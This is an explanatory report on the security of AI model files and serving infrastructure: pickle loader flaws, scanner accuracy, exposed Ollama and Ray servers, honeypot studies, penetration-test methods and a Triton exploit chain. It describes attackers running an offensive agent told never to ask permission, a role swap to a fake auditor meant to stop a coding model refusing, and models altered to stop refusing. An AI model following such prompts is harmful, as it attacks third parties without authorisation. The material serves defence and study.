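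The restricted loader has also had flaws. In April 2025, Ji'an Zhou, credited with the discovery in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, showed that a malicious file could run code even with weights_only on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected, with a fix in 2.6.0. Zhou pointed out in the advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, that PyTorch's documentation had described this setting as safe.

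Zhou also found CVE-2026-24747, a flaw in the same loader that became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the loader let a file apply an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object. It also failed to check that a file contained the amount of data it declared. Either mistake could corrupt memory and might let an attacker run code. This flaw is closer to the llama.cpp bugs than to ordinary pickle attacks, because the attacker doesn't need to call a forbidden function. A CISA assessment from 30 January, included in GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), records no exploitation.

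PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes the newer flaw. Operators who had upgraded to 2.6.0 to fix the older one had to upgrade again, and some had no packaged fix to install. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable, and one of those packages was version 2.6.0.

### A separate policy for each library

PickleBall, the tool Kellas and colleagues built, replaces PyTorch's single list with a policy for each machine-learning library. It relies on the library's source code to show what a legitimate model from that library can contain. It starts with the class that defines the model, finds the type of each of its parts, and repeats this for the parts of those parts until it finds nothing new. The resulting policy has one list of what a pickle may import and another of what it may call. Across the 16 libraries in the study, the policies allowed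 between 767 and 1,816 imports but at most 64 calls.

Reading source code can miss parts of an object, because Python programs can add them while they run. When a file imports something unexpected, PickleBall therefore replaces the import with a dummy object and raises an error only if the program tries to use the dummy. This lets through models that contain leftovers from training that aren't needed to run them, such as settings for the training algorithm.

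Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models. It blocked all the malicious files and loaded 201 of the harmless models, a false-alarm rate of 20.2%. PyTorch's weights_only also blocked every malicious file but loaded only 157 harmless models, which makes its false-alarm rate 37.7%. (Qin and colleagues later examined one of the 84 malicious files and found that it was harmless, which hardly changes the result.)

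The false-alarm rates depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. All 95 harmless models that weights_only rejected came from four libraries, and more than half came from one, the YOLO software for recognising objects in images. The 15.4% from the larger survey is a better guide to how often an ordinary user would have problems. YOLO also accounts for 44 of the 51 models PickleBall rejected, mainly because YOLO files refer to the same functions under inconsistent names, which looks like a problem an engineer could fix.

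Other limits will be harder to remove. A user must know which library a file belongs to before choosing a policy. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. An attacker might also build an attack from permitted calls. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule one out.

### Scanners

A scanner examines a file before anyone loads it. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models and shows the results on each model's page. Most scanners compare the names of the functions a file imports with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both.

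The names of the functions a model file calls are weak evidence that the file is malicious. Python's getattr function, which fetches a named part of an object, is useful to attackers, but YOLO models also use it to rebuild themselves. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand the 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Hugging Face had marked another 2,998 files "caution", about a third of the files that had a scan result. Users who see that many warnings will probably start to ignore them.

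DITTO, Qin and colleagues' own scanner, is designed to determine what a file does with the functions it imports. The normal loading software finds the pickle inside the model file, then DITTO intercepts the pickle and imitates the Pickle Machine. It runs routine instructions as usual, but when it reaches a sensitive step, such as an unfamiliar import or a call, it records the step and its inputs without carrying it out. It then discards everything unconnected to those steps, which shortens the record by almost 90% on average. A language model uses what remains to classify the file as either rebuilding a model or doing something else.

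Three studies measured how well these tools work. In the table, a false alarm means a tool flagged or refused a harmless file. The error rates cover only files for which the tool returned a verdict.

| Tool | Tested by | Malicious files missed | False alarms | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights_only | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 37.7% | None |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 20.2% | None |
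| ModelTracer | Kellas and colleagues | 47.6% | 0% | None |
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 10.7% | 6.3% | None |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% | 4.9% | 20.7% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% | 1.7% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% | 1.1% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

The remaining study, *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), comes from eBay and concentrates on the last column. Lan and colleagues made their own test files and sorted them into 70 malicious and 65 harmless families, each containing a file and any renamed copies. ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it reached one for only 49.6% of the families and gave none for 48 of the 70 malicious ones. An operator who treated a missing verdict as a pass would have let those 48 malicious families through.

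ModelAudit, another scanner in that study, caught all 70 malicious families but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones (92.3%). Fickling caught 60 malicious families and flagged all 50 harmless ones that it judged. Combining the scanners did not help, because ModelAudit already caught everything and adding others could not remove its false alarms. Lan and colleagues note in the scanners' defence that many of the harmless files contained constructions that could run code, even though they did nothing bad. A cautious company might want such files flagged.

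DITTO has by far the best results in the table. At the measured false-alarm rates, 10,000 harmless files would produce about 70 false warnings from DITTO and nearly 2,900 from PickleScan. But DITTO's results depend on which language model it uses. Qin and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the main test. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that ran a command without doing damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. An attacker can also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO still caught the attack in the one such test Qin and colleagues ran, but a single test is weak evidence that it resists this tactic.

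### ShadowPickle

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested five open-source scanners on 3,000 malicious models built to evade detection, 1,000 with each of three techniques. The scanners missed the malicious model in 48.5% of the 15,000 tests. PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the models. Fickling caught all of them, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 ordinary models, so its warnings did almost nothing to distinguish malicious models from ordinary ones.

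The strongest technique evaded detection in 63% of tests. PyTorch's weights_only setting accepted 961 of the 1,000 models made with this technique, and an example that Pradhan and colleagues uploaded to Hugging Face passed all five of the site's scanners.

The attack against weights_only works only if the victim also installs an extra package from the attacker. This weakens the result considerably, since anyone who installs that package has already put the attacker's code on their machine. The attack is still realistic, because model pages often ask users to install extra packages and people tend to comply. A scanner that checks only the model file can't detect an attack that is partly in a separate package. DITTO might miss these models too, because it uses PyTorch's list of permitted functions to decide which imports to examine. Neither paper reports testing DITTO on them.

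### Flagged models in real projects

A warning on a model's page helps only if developers act on it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models, in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. Another 1,239 web applications hosted by Hugging Face referred to flagged models.

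These numbers do not mean that 5,040 projects contain malware. The most referenced model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The flagged set also includes Ultralytics/YOLO11, which DITTO found harmless after analyzing its use of getattr. Given scanners' false-alarm rates, many other flags are probably wrong too.

Nguyen and colleagues examined in detail how 1,156 Python files load models. None of the files checked a model's origin or compared the model file with a known fingerprint. Of the 554 loading steps relevant to the flagged flaws, 553 met the conditions for the flaw. Most involved deserialisation. In 272 cases the developer used a loading function that offers no safeguard, and in 261 the developer left out or disabled an available one.

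The figure of 261 is likely too high for up-to-date systems. It includes code that calls PyTorch's loading function without specifying weights_only, a restriction that PyTorch has applied by default since version 2.6. Code that is dangerous with an older version can therefore be fairly safe with a newer one, and an operator needs the inventory to tell which version each machine runs.

### Does safetensors solve the problem?

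For the weights file itself, using safetensors instead of pickle is sound. A safetensors file contains no instructions for Python to run, and Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have examined the format. A loader can still mishandle a file of numbers, as llama.cpp did with tensors, but a patch can fix that without changing the format.

The protection applies only if the program loads the safetensors file. Developers who convert a model often leave the old pickle beside the new file for older software, and a program written before the conversion may still load it. Many developers have not converted their models. Hugging Face has a tool that converts a PyTorch model and sends its owner a request to add the new file. Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 of these requests up to 2024 and found that most developers had ignored them. Adapted copies also tend to keep the original's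 format. Nguyen and colleagues traced 24 models derived from one popular text classifier with a flagged pickle file, and only four had moved to safetensors.

A safetensors file contains a model's weights but not its architecture (the sequence of calculations that uses them), so the code for that has to come from somewhere else. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, includes the code for common architectures. For an unusual one, the model's repository can supply its own Python files, which Transformers is supposed to run only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code to true. A user who does this is running a stranger's program, whatever format the weights are in. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where developers had switched the option on for a flagged model.

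In June 2026 it emerged that leaving the option off had not been enough either. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported that Pluto Security had found a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that bypassed this protection. Every Transformers model comes with a small text file of settings, config.json. According to *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, an attacker could add a setting to this file that named another repository. When a victim loaded the model in the normal way, Transformers downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it with all the victim's privileges. The attack needed no pickle file, so it could work even with a model whose weights were entirely in safetensors.

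Version 5.3.0 fixes the flaw, but sources disagree about which earlier versions are affected. INCIBE lists all of them as vulnerable, while *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) lists only 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. For an operator with an older version, upgrading is safer than relying on the narrower range.

This mistake was one of several. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a flaw in how Transformers 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model for matching images. Even if the user set trust_remote_code to false, the loader used the value in the model's own config.json for part of the loading, so whoever wrote that file could grant the permission that the user had refused. The two vLLM files that ignored this setting had a similar flaw. All three flaws were in the code around the weights, so changing the file format would not fix them.

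An operator can still get most of the benefit of safetensors by closing these gaps separately. Transformers has a setting that restricts it to loading weights from safetensors files, and the operator can delete leftover pickles from the company's own copy of a model. Hugging Face advises users to pin a model to one exact version, so that they don't load files its owner changed after they were reviewed. Loading a new model first on a machine with no credentials or internet access also helps. An attack using CVE-2026-4372 would have failed there, because Transformers could not have downloaded the attacker's code.

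## Exposed AI services and the attacks on them

An attacker who finds a model server open to the internet can start at once, often without exploiting a software flaw, whereas one who publishes a malicious model has to wait for somebody to download it. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, has no login of its own, so anyone who can reach an Ollama server can normally run its models, add new ones and delete existing ones.

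### Four conditions

A service is exposed if people who should not be able to reach it can. It is vulnerable if it has a flaw that lets someone break its security policy. Attackers exploit a flaw when they use it in a real attack, and a system is compromised once an attacker controls it or has taken data from it.

A service can be exposed without a software flaw. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 Ollama servers open to the internet in February 2026. Roughly 1,000 of them ran versions with a known flaw that gives an attacker control. The other 11,000 or so did not, but strangers could still use their computing power for free. A service can also be vulnerable without being exposed, such as an unpatched llama.cpp RPC server on a laptop that accepts no outside connections.

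Attackers can also exploit a flaw without compromising a real system, because some of their targets are honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers do. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, runs such servers. Its *Proof Over Prediction* reports that they received nearly 600 attack requests aimed at CVE-2026-40217, a LiteLLM flaw, the first within five days of the flaw's publication.

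Exposure makes other flaws more dangerous. CVE-2024-37032, a flaw in how Ollama handled file paths, could be exploited remotely because operators had opened Ollama to the network. LeakIX points out that if Ollama has no login, strangers will be able to exploit every future flaw in it too. This is one reason exposure matters when operators set patch deadlines.

When first installed, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to connect to itself, so it is not exposed. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* notes that changing one setting opens it to everyone. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) report in *InferD* that Ollama's own instructions for serving several users include that change. They argue that exposure on this scale is therefore predictable and not explained by carelessness alone.

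### Counting open services

In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) counted exposed services across 15 frameworks, from inference engines to chat interfaces. For each framework, they listed features visible from outside, such as its usual port, the title of its web page or a phrase in its replies. They searched for these features in FOFA, a search engine that indexes machines on the internet, and checked some of the results by hand. By 20 April 2025, they had found 320,102 services, nearly half of them running Ollama.

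Services in this count might still require a password, so Hou and colleagues sampled some from 13 of the frameworks and sent them requests without credentials. The share that accepted these requests varied greatly between frameworks.

| Framework | Services found | Sample | Answered without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 80.5% |
| Gradio | 9,729 | 370 | 16.2% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 14.0% |
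| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 375 | 11.2% |
| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 353 | 10.2% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 2.8% |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 381 | 0.5% |

Hou and colleagues don't report what share of all the services responded to requests without a login, but multiplying each framework's rate by its count suggests about 133,000, or 42%. Ollama accounts for about 94% of those.

The vLLM figure is suspiciously low, since vLLM requires no key by default. Many of the entries may not have been working vLLM servers. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 "instances" under one domain, nellasushi.es, that shared two IP addresses. They attribute such clusters to copied installations, but decoys or a single web server returning misleading page titles could produce the same pattern.

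Of the sampled Ollama servers, 75% answered a request to list their models, two-thirds a request to download a new model, 57% a request to generate text and 28% a request to delete a model. Hou and colleagues say they sent only harmless, read-only requests, so the last figure shows only that strangers could reach the delete command. An actual deletion might not have worked. Some of the lower figures look doubtful, because only nine servers reported their version while 289 listed their models, and Ollama gives out both without a login.

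Just over 40% of the services (129,811) used unencrypted HTTP, which lets anyone on the route between user and server read the prompts and answers. This weakness is separate from a missing login, because a server can encrypt its traffic and still accept requests from anyone.

*State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026), from the internet-scanning company Censys, reports over 294,000 IP addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools in July 2026, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The number exposing LiteLLM nearly doubled. Hou and colleagues' 2025 total of 320,102 is higher but not directly comparable, because they counted services, several of which can share an address, and used a different list of tools. The rise of about 60% in Censys's own counts over nine months is better evidence of the trend.

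### What scans miss and miscount

Even for Ollama alone, the number of exposed servers counted depends heavily on the method. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) began with 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025. More than half were in one Amazon network, and over 70% of those offered 49 or more services at once. At Hetzner, another large hosting company, no host offered more than 26. The hosts with the most services may have been decoys imitating dozens of them, since a real server seldom runs so many. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, which halved the total. It then sent two short questions to each remaining server, and about 1,500 responded to at least one.

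| Source | What the figure counts | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | Hosts seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Hou and colleagues | Services in FOFA's index, April 2025 | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS | Persistent core of those hosts | 23,000 |
| Censys | Hosts on one day, September 2025 | 21,100 |
| LeakIX | Exposed instances, February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Censys | Hosts on that day without likely decoys | 10,600 |
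| Censys | Hosts that answered a question | about 1,500 |

The largest of these figures is more than a hundred times the smallest. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts only once, and many of those were probably home computers that their owners later switched off or that changed address. The total over 293 days is a fair measure of how many people have made the mistake. The single-day figures are more relevant to an attacker looking for a server today. The figure of 1,500 may be too low, because a request to a slow machine can time out before its model replies.

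Scans also miss some servers. Over a quarter of the Ollama servers Censys found were not on the usual port, so a scan of that port alone would have missed them. Scans from the internet cannot detect a server that is open to everyone on a company's or university's internal network, where a dishonest employee or an intruder could use it. Scans also cover little of IPv6, the newer and far larger set of internet addresses. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirmed only one exposed Ollama server, but it mainly surveyed routers and similar equipment and warns against concluding that exposure on IPv6 is negligible.

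### What attackers do with an open server

For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four fake Ollama servers for 84 days, from June to September 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university. All four returned prepared answers instead of running a model, and the two more elaborate ones could also do simple arithmetic and remember a visitor's earlier requests.

The four servers recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% were only for information, such as which models the server had. Most requests to generate text were also tests, and 31,639 of them were arithmetic problems like seven times eight. A correct answer shows that a working model is behind the address.

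A small share went further. Elzer and colleagues recorded 3,832 requests to download models, from only 45 addresses. Some were for models altered to stop refusing requests. In others, attackers gave a file path instead of a model name, hoping to read cloud credentials or private keys. Attackers also tried to install cryptocurrency miners. One group tried to create models instructed to ask users for Bitcoin, which Elzer and colleagues call "begware". Only 19 prompts were for harmful content such as drug recipes, so hardly anyone seems to have wanted the servers for that.

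Harmless research scanners send many of the same questions as attackers, so the hostile share is hard to estimate. Zenity recorded about 60,000 requests that only checked whether its decoys were responding. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* attributes the activity to a broad malicious campaign, partly because security databases had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. But high volume is weak evidence of hostility, since research scanners also send many requests. One source's activity is much harder to explain as research, because it tried 40 different keys on a fake LiteLLM gateway, including sk-1234, a placeholder that many operators never change.

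GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* makes a better argument for hostile intent. Some of the computers mapping AI servers were already known for attacks on published flaws, and GreyNoise concludes that a professional group was building lists of targets.

Open servers are valuable to attackers because computing power costs money. Zenity found one group that had used up its paid credit with a model provider and set five AI agents to fall back on an exposed server. Other attackers resell the access. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation, discovered by Pillar Security, that found open AI servers, checked that they worked and made money from the access. Resale might also explain the 172 instructions Elzer and colleagues found telling the model to pretend to be a more capable one. A seller would have reason to pass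 off a small model as an expensive one, although Elzer and colleagues do not establish who sent the instructions.

### Other people's models as attack tools

An AI agent is a program that gets its next step from a model, carries out that step and sends back the result. The program and the model can run on different machines, so an attacker can keep the agent and its hacking tools on one computer and have it use a model on a stranger's Ollama server. Because the server keeps no memory between requests, the agent sends its full instructions, list of tools and conversation each time.

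Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who did this with its decoys. Zenity states the period as March to May 2026, but all the activity it gives dates for took place on 19 and 20 March.

One attacker sent a fake Ollama server a 140,000-character prompt containing the instructions for Strix, a penetration-testing agent. The prompt included orders to attack a French auction site, take at least 2,000 steps and never ask for permission. Repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was supervising. Zenity stopped the attempt before it made any progress.

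Another operator sent descriptions of 150 tools from HexStrike AI to a different decoy. HexStrike AI is a package that lets a model run programs for scanning networks, guessing passwords and breaking into cloud accounts. The operator named no target and seems to have been testing the set-up.

The last connected OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to a fake LiteLLM gateway that accepted a placeholder key. The messages in its 18 requests were greetings, but it had replaced the agent's usual instructions with a made-up role as an auditor with "maximum legal and administrative authorization", apparently to stop the model refusing to help analyse websites' code.

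The Strix case is the most serious because it had a real target. An authorised tester could also use Strix, but would be unlikely to send a client's details to an unknown server. The Codex case is the weakest evidence of an attack, though it was still an attempt to use somebody else's gateway. Zenity argues that the three addresses deserve more scrutiny because security databases had not flagged them. This contradicts its report on scanning, which treated such flags as the evidence of malice.

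Honeypots record what attackers try but can't show what happens after a successful break-in. Hammouchi and Lenzini, whose decoys also return prepared answers, accept that an attacker who tests whether the server can reason will recognise a fake. This evidence therefore probably misses the most careful attackers. Attacks on Ray compromised real systems, so they provide some of the missing evidence.

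### Ray and the ShadowRay campaigns

Ray is an open-source framework developed by Anyscale that spreads Python programs over a cluster of machines. Its dashboard includes an interface for submitting jobs. A job can be any command, and by default Ray runs it without checking who sent it. Anyone who can reach the dashboard can therefore execute code remotely through a normal feature of the product. The CVE catalogue lists this as CVE-2023-48022, and Ray's maintainers dispute the entry.

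Oligo Security publicised the first attacks, which it named ShadowRay, in March 2024. The attackers had used exposed clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by a different group. Oligo detected this campaign in November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024.

The group first sent many dashboards a small job that made the machine running it contact an address the group controlled. Contact from a machine confirmed that it would run the group's commands. The group then used Ray's scheduler to start its program on every machine in those clusters. The program took about 60% of the available processors, few enough that the owner might not notice, and disguised itself as an ordinary system process. It also shut down rival gangs' miners. Infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from GitLab,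 a site for sharing code. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and by 10 November they were using GitHub instead.

Other criminals also began trying to exploit the Ray flaw. TXOne Networks, a security company, recorded 803 attempts in the last quarter of 2025, up from a few scattered ones in 2024. It attributes the 2025 attempts to several competing botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines.

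Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000, based on the search engine Shodan, though they acknowledge that some are honeypots. Censys's total for all 43 AI tools in October 2025 was about 183,000, so either Censys did not count Ray or the Shodan figure includes many results that are not separate clusters. The Shodan figure cannot be used to estimate how many clusters the attackers compromised.

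### Is a documented danger a vulnerability?

Both sides agree on what Ray does but disagree about whose security policy should apply. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the maintainers say Ray belongs in a "strictly-controlled network environment". Under that policy, everyone who can reach the cluster is allowed to run code on it. In the maintainers' view, a stranger who submits a job has therefore exploited the operator's mistake in opening the network, not a flaw in Ray.

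The CVE entry also causes security scanners that look up version numbers to flag well-isolated clusters along with exposed ones. Operators cannot clear the warning by upgrading, because no release was listed as a fix when Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote.

But most operators want only certain people to run jobs, and Ray's default settings do not enforce this. NVD and OSV both list the behaviour as a vulnerability, which helps because operators check their inventories against CVE numbers, and many would never learn of a danger described only in the documentation. Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing, as it did with the vLLM service whose PyTorch component listened on every connection.

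The case for calling it a vulnerability is stronger. Ray's developers could prevent most of these attacks by requiring a login whenever the dashboard accepts outside connections. Otherwise, thousands of operators must each configure a firewall correctly. A login would inconvenience users of a closed research cluster, but a hijacking would do far more harm. The maintainers are still right that strangers pose little risk to a properly isolated installation, so operators cannot judge the urgency from the CVE number alone. The same dispute now extends to Ollama, whose missing login is listed as CVE-2025-63389.

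After the first campaign, Ray's maintainers published guidance that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". Some related flaws received patches, but the one behind ShadowRay still had none in November 2025. In October 2026, Hammouchi and Lenzini still described the dashboard as unauthenticated by design. An optional login would help only the operators who switched it on. LiteLLM has one, but it accepts any key until the operator sets a master key. Lumelsky and Elbaz direct Ray users to an open-source tool that checks a cluster's configuration for accidental exposure.

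## Penetration testing of a model-serving system

An attacker may be able to get into a model-serving system even if every dashboard has a login and the inference engine is on a private network. One way to find out is a penetration test, in which authorised testers attack the real system for a limited time. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) write in NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* that most such tests look for combinations of flaws that give an attacker more access than any one flaw would. Testers use many of the same tools as criminals, and their work is legal only with the owner's permission.

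### Other ways to look for flaws

Four other methods are easy to confuse with a penetration test. Each can find things that the rest would probably miss.

| Method | What happens | A finding the other methods would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | A program compares the software on many machines with a list of known flaws | An outdated llama.cpp on one of 3,000 machines, outside the testers' scope |
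| Code audit | Specialists read the source code | An unsafe use of pickle in a feature the operator plans to switch on next month |
| Bug bounty | A company pays outsiders who report flaws, all year round | A leak between customers that an update introduced three weeks after the test |
| Red-teaming of a model | Testers write prompts to make the model misbehave | A document that gets the assistant to write dangerous instructions, although every program works correctly |
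| Penetration test | Testers attack the running system | An internal monitoring page that displays the password to the storage holding the weights |

No scanner would report the password on the monitoring page, because it isn't a published flaw in any product. An auditor reading vLLM's source code would not see the company's passwords, and outside bug bounty hunters could not open the internal page.

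A scan takes little effort and can cover every machine, but someone has to check the results. Scarfone and colleagues point out that scanners often report flaws that do not exist, and that they rate each flaw separately even if several minor ones add up to a serious one. Testers usually start with a scan and then try to exploit what it found, which shows whether a flaw is real.

The term "red team" is particularly confusing. In AI companies it usually means people who probe a model's behaviour, but in older security usage it means attackers who work without the IT staff's knowledge, partly to see whether the staff notice. Scarfone and colleagues call this covert testing. It shows everyday security more accurately, but it costs more and misses many flaws because the testers have to work slowly to avoid detection. A company that orders a red team for its chatbot should say in the contract which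 kind it wants.

### Permission and scope

Suppose a company rents GPU machines from a cloud provider and runs vLLM on them behind a LiteLLM gateway. The gateway forwards the hardest questions to a model vendor's paid service, and employees can upload models they have adapted.

Before anyone tests this system, the company's management must approve the test in writing. A document called the rules of engagement lists the addresses the testers may attack, the permitted hours and the forbidden techniques. It must also cover how the testers handle any data they see and whom they call if something breaks at night.

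The company can authorize testing only on systems it controls. The cloud provider owns the physical hosts and the network, which other customers may also be using. Providers commonly let customers attack the machines they rent but forbid floods of traffic and attempts to reach the physical host. To test for a container escape like the one in NVIDIA's toolkit, the company would need the provider's consent or a physical machine it owns.

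The model vendor's consent also matters, because anything the testers send through the gateway may reach the vendor's servers, where it could look like an attack and get the company's account suspended. If the vendor refuses, the company can replace the vendor's service during the test with a small program that returns fixed answers. The testers can then examine the gateway but not the vendor's service.

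Scarfone and colleagues also advise testers to check who owns every public address on the list before they begin. This is easy to overlook in a cloud, where providers reassign addresses, so last month's list may include someone else's server.

### Threat model and mapping

A threat model sets out who might attack, where they would start and what they would want. The company in the example might consider a stranger on the internet, a customer with a valid key, an employee who can upload a model, and an intruder who already controls one office computer. Scarfone and colleagues recommend running the outsider's attack first, because testers who started with an insider's attack would learn things about the network that a real outsider would not know.

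What an attacker would want depends on the company. If it serves an unmodified public model, stolen weights are no loss, and the testers should concentrate on whether an attacker could read customers' conversations, steal cloud credentials or use computing time for free. If the company's main asset is a model it trained itself, testing access to the weights may deserve most of the budget.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation for software security, published the first version of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025. The guide has a chapter on threat modelling followed by 32 tests divided among four layers.

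| Layer | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, toxic output |
| Model | 7 | Evasion attacks, poisoned training sets |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Supply-chain tampering, resource exhaustion, plugin boundaries, capability misuse, poisoned fine-tuning, theft of a model during development |
| Data | 5 | Exposed training data, consent |

The guide is a useful checklist, but its six infrastructure tests are not enough for testing a model-serving system. None of their titles mentions open ports or missing logins, the weaknesses involved in the SGLang, LightLLM and Ray cases. Many of the application and model tests concern the model's output. A tester could combine the guide with NIST's older manual, which doesn't cover AI but covers networks thoroughly.

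Next, the testers map the system by finding which machines respond, on which ports, and what software they run. They should do this from several places, such as the internet, the office network and a neighbouring container, because an engine spread over several GPUs opens internal channels that may be visible from only some of these places. Comparing this map with the company's inventory often produces the first findings. A running service that is missing from the inventory is a problem even if it has no known flaw, since nobody will patch it.

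### Testing each layer without harming users

Penetration tests can break the systems they test. Scarfone and colleagues say that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never eliminate it. Model-serving systems are especially easy to disrupt because many live users share a few expensive GPUs. In experiments with the GRIEF fuzzer, one client sending valid requests made everyone else wait many seconds for an answer.

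Testers can attack a replica of the system, but a second set of GPUs may cost more than the test itself. Many infrastructure flaws do not depend on the size of the model, so a replica can run the same software with a tiny model on one cheap GPU. It still needs the same features switched on, such as video input, since some flaws affect only servers that use them.

A replica also lacks the live system's firewall rules, passwords and forgotten accounts, which often let attackers in. It therefore makes sense to split the testing between the replica and the live system.

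| Layer | On the live system | On the replica |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Can one customer's key open another customer's records? | Can a malformed key alter the database query? |
| Inference engine | Which ports respond, and from where? | Do hostile images, links or bursts of requests crash it or corrupt answers? |
| Management interfaces | Is there a login? | What could someone do without one? |
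| Model loading | Who can upload a model, and who reviews it? | Can an uploaded file run code? |
| GPU and container | Which driver and toolkit versions are present? | Can a program get out of its container? |
| Storage | Which accounts can read the weights? | Do the same access rules stop a test account? |

Testers should check management interfaces early. Operators use these pages and commands to submit jobs and to load or delete models, so they can give an attacker more control than the chat interface does. If testers find an open Ray dashboard, they can submit a job that prints the machine's name. This proves they can run code there, so they don't need to go further.

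To test the upload path, the testers can submit a model file containing code that only writes a line to a log. If the line appears, the company's scanner and loading settings have both failed. They should also try a model with safe weights and a settings file that refers to code elsewhere, because the Transformers flaw of 2026 worked that way.

Testers can show that they have access to the model's weights without copying them. A copy would be one more thing for the company to protect, and a large model may take up hundreds of gigabytes. The company can put a small marker file in the same folder as the weights, with the same permissions, for the testers to quote as proof.

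Users' conversations raise the same difficulty. To check whether data leaks between customers, the testers can open two accounts, enter an invented phrase in one and look for it in the other. They can do this without reading anyone's real messages, but they could miss a leak that affects only certain real accounts.

A successful attack usually leads to more mapping. Scarfone and colleagues describe four phases (planning, discovery, attack and reporting), with a loop from attack back to discovery. In the example, the testers might get into the vLLM machine and find a cloud credential that opens a storage account invisible from outside. They would then map that account before deciding whether to continue. The rules of engagement can require them to stop before any step that would do damage.

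### Report, repair and retest

A good report describes each route through the system from start to finish, with evidence for every step. A list sorted by severity would separate the vLLM flaw from the credential, and an engineer might fix one and postpone the other. Fixing either would block that route, but the company should fix both because another flaw could lead to the same credential.

The report should also state what the testers did not examine. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends agreeing on the minimum coverage before the test and reporting every category left out, on the principle that "coverage gaps are findings". For example, the client needs to know if the testers never tried the upload path because the replica was late.

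After the test, the testers remove their tools, accounts and uploaded models, and the company replaces every password and key the testers saw. Its engineers then fix the flaws found in the test.

In the retest, the testers repeat the original attack from the same starting point, because checking that the version number has changed is not enough. SGLang's filter for pickled data appeared to fix the flaw until somebody bypassed it, so the testers should also try close variants of the attack.

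### The Triton chain

Triton is NVIDIA's open-source server for running models built with many different frameworks. In 2025 Wiz examined the part that runs models written in Python, which several other parts of Triton also depend on. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains how an attacker with no prior access could combine several flaws there to take over the server. Wiz studied NVIDIA's product rather than a customer's system, but it reasoned as a penetration tester would.

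Triton's Python backend uses two processes, one that handles requests and one that loads and runs the model. They exchange data through areas of shared memory that both can read and write. Any program that knows an area's name may be able to use it, so Triton's security depended on keeping the names of its own areas private. Each name ends in a random identifier with about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, which makes guessing it infeasible.

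The chain began with a small information leak. If a client sent a certain kind of very large request, the backend ran out of space and returned an error message containing the full name of the private memory area. On its own, the name seems almost harmless, since it reveals no customer data or password.

Triton also lets clients register an area of shared memory by name. It then reads inputs from that area and writes results back to it, which avoids copying large amounts of data. But Triton did not check whether a name belonged to the client or to one of Triton's own private areas, so an attacker could register the leaked name and then read and change the backend's private memory with ordinary requests.

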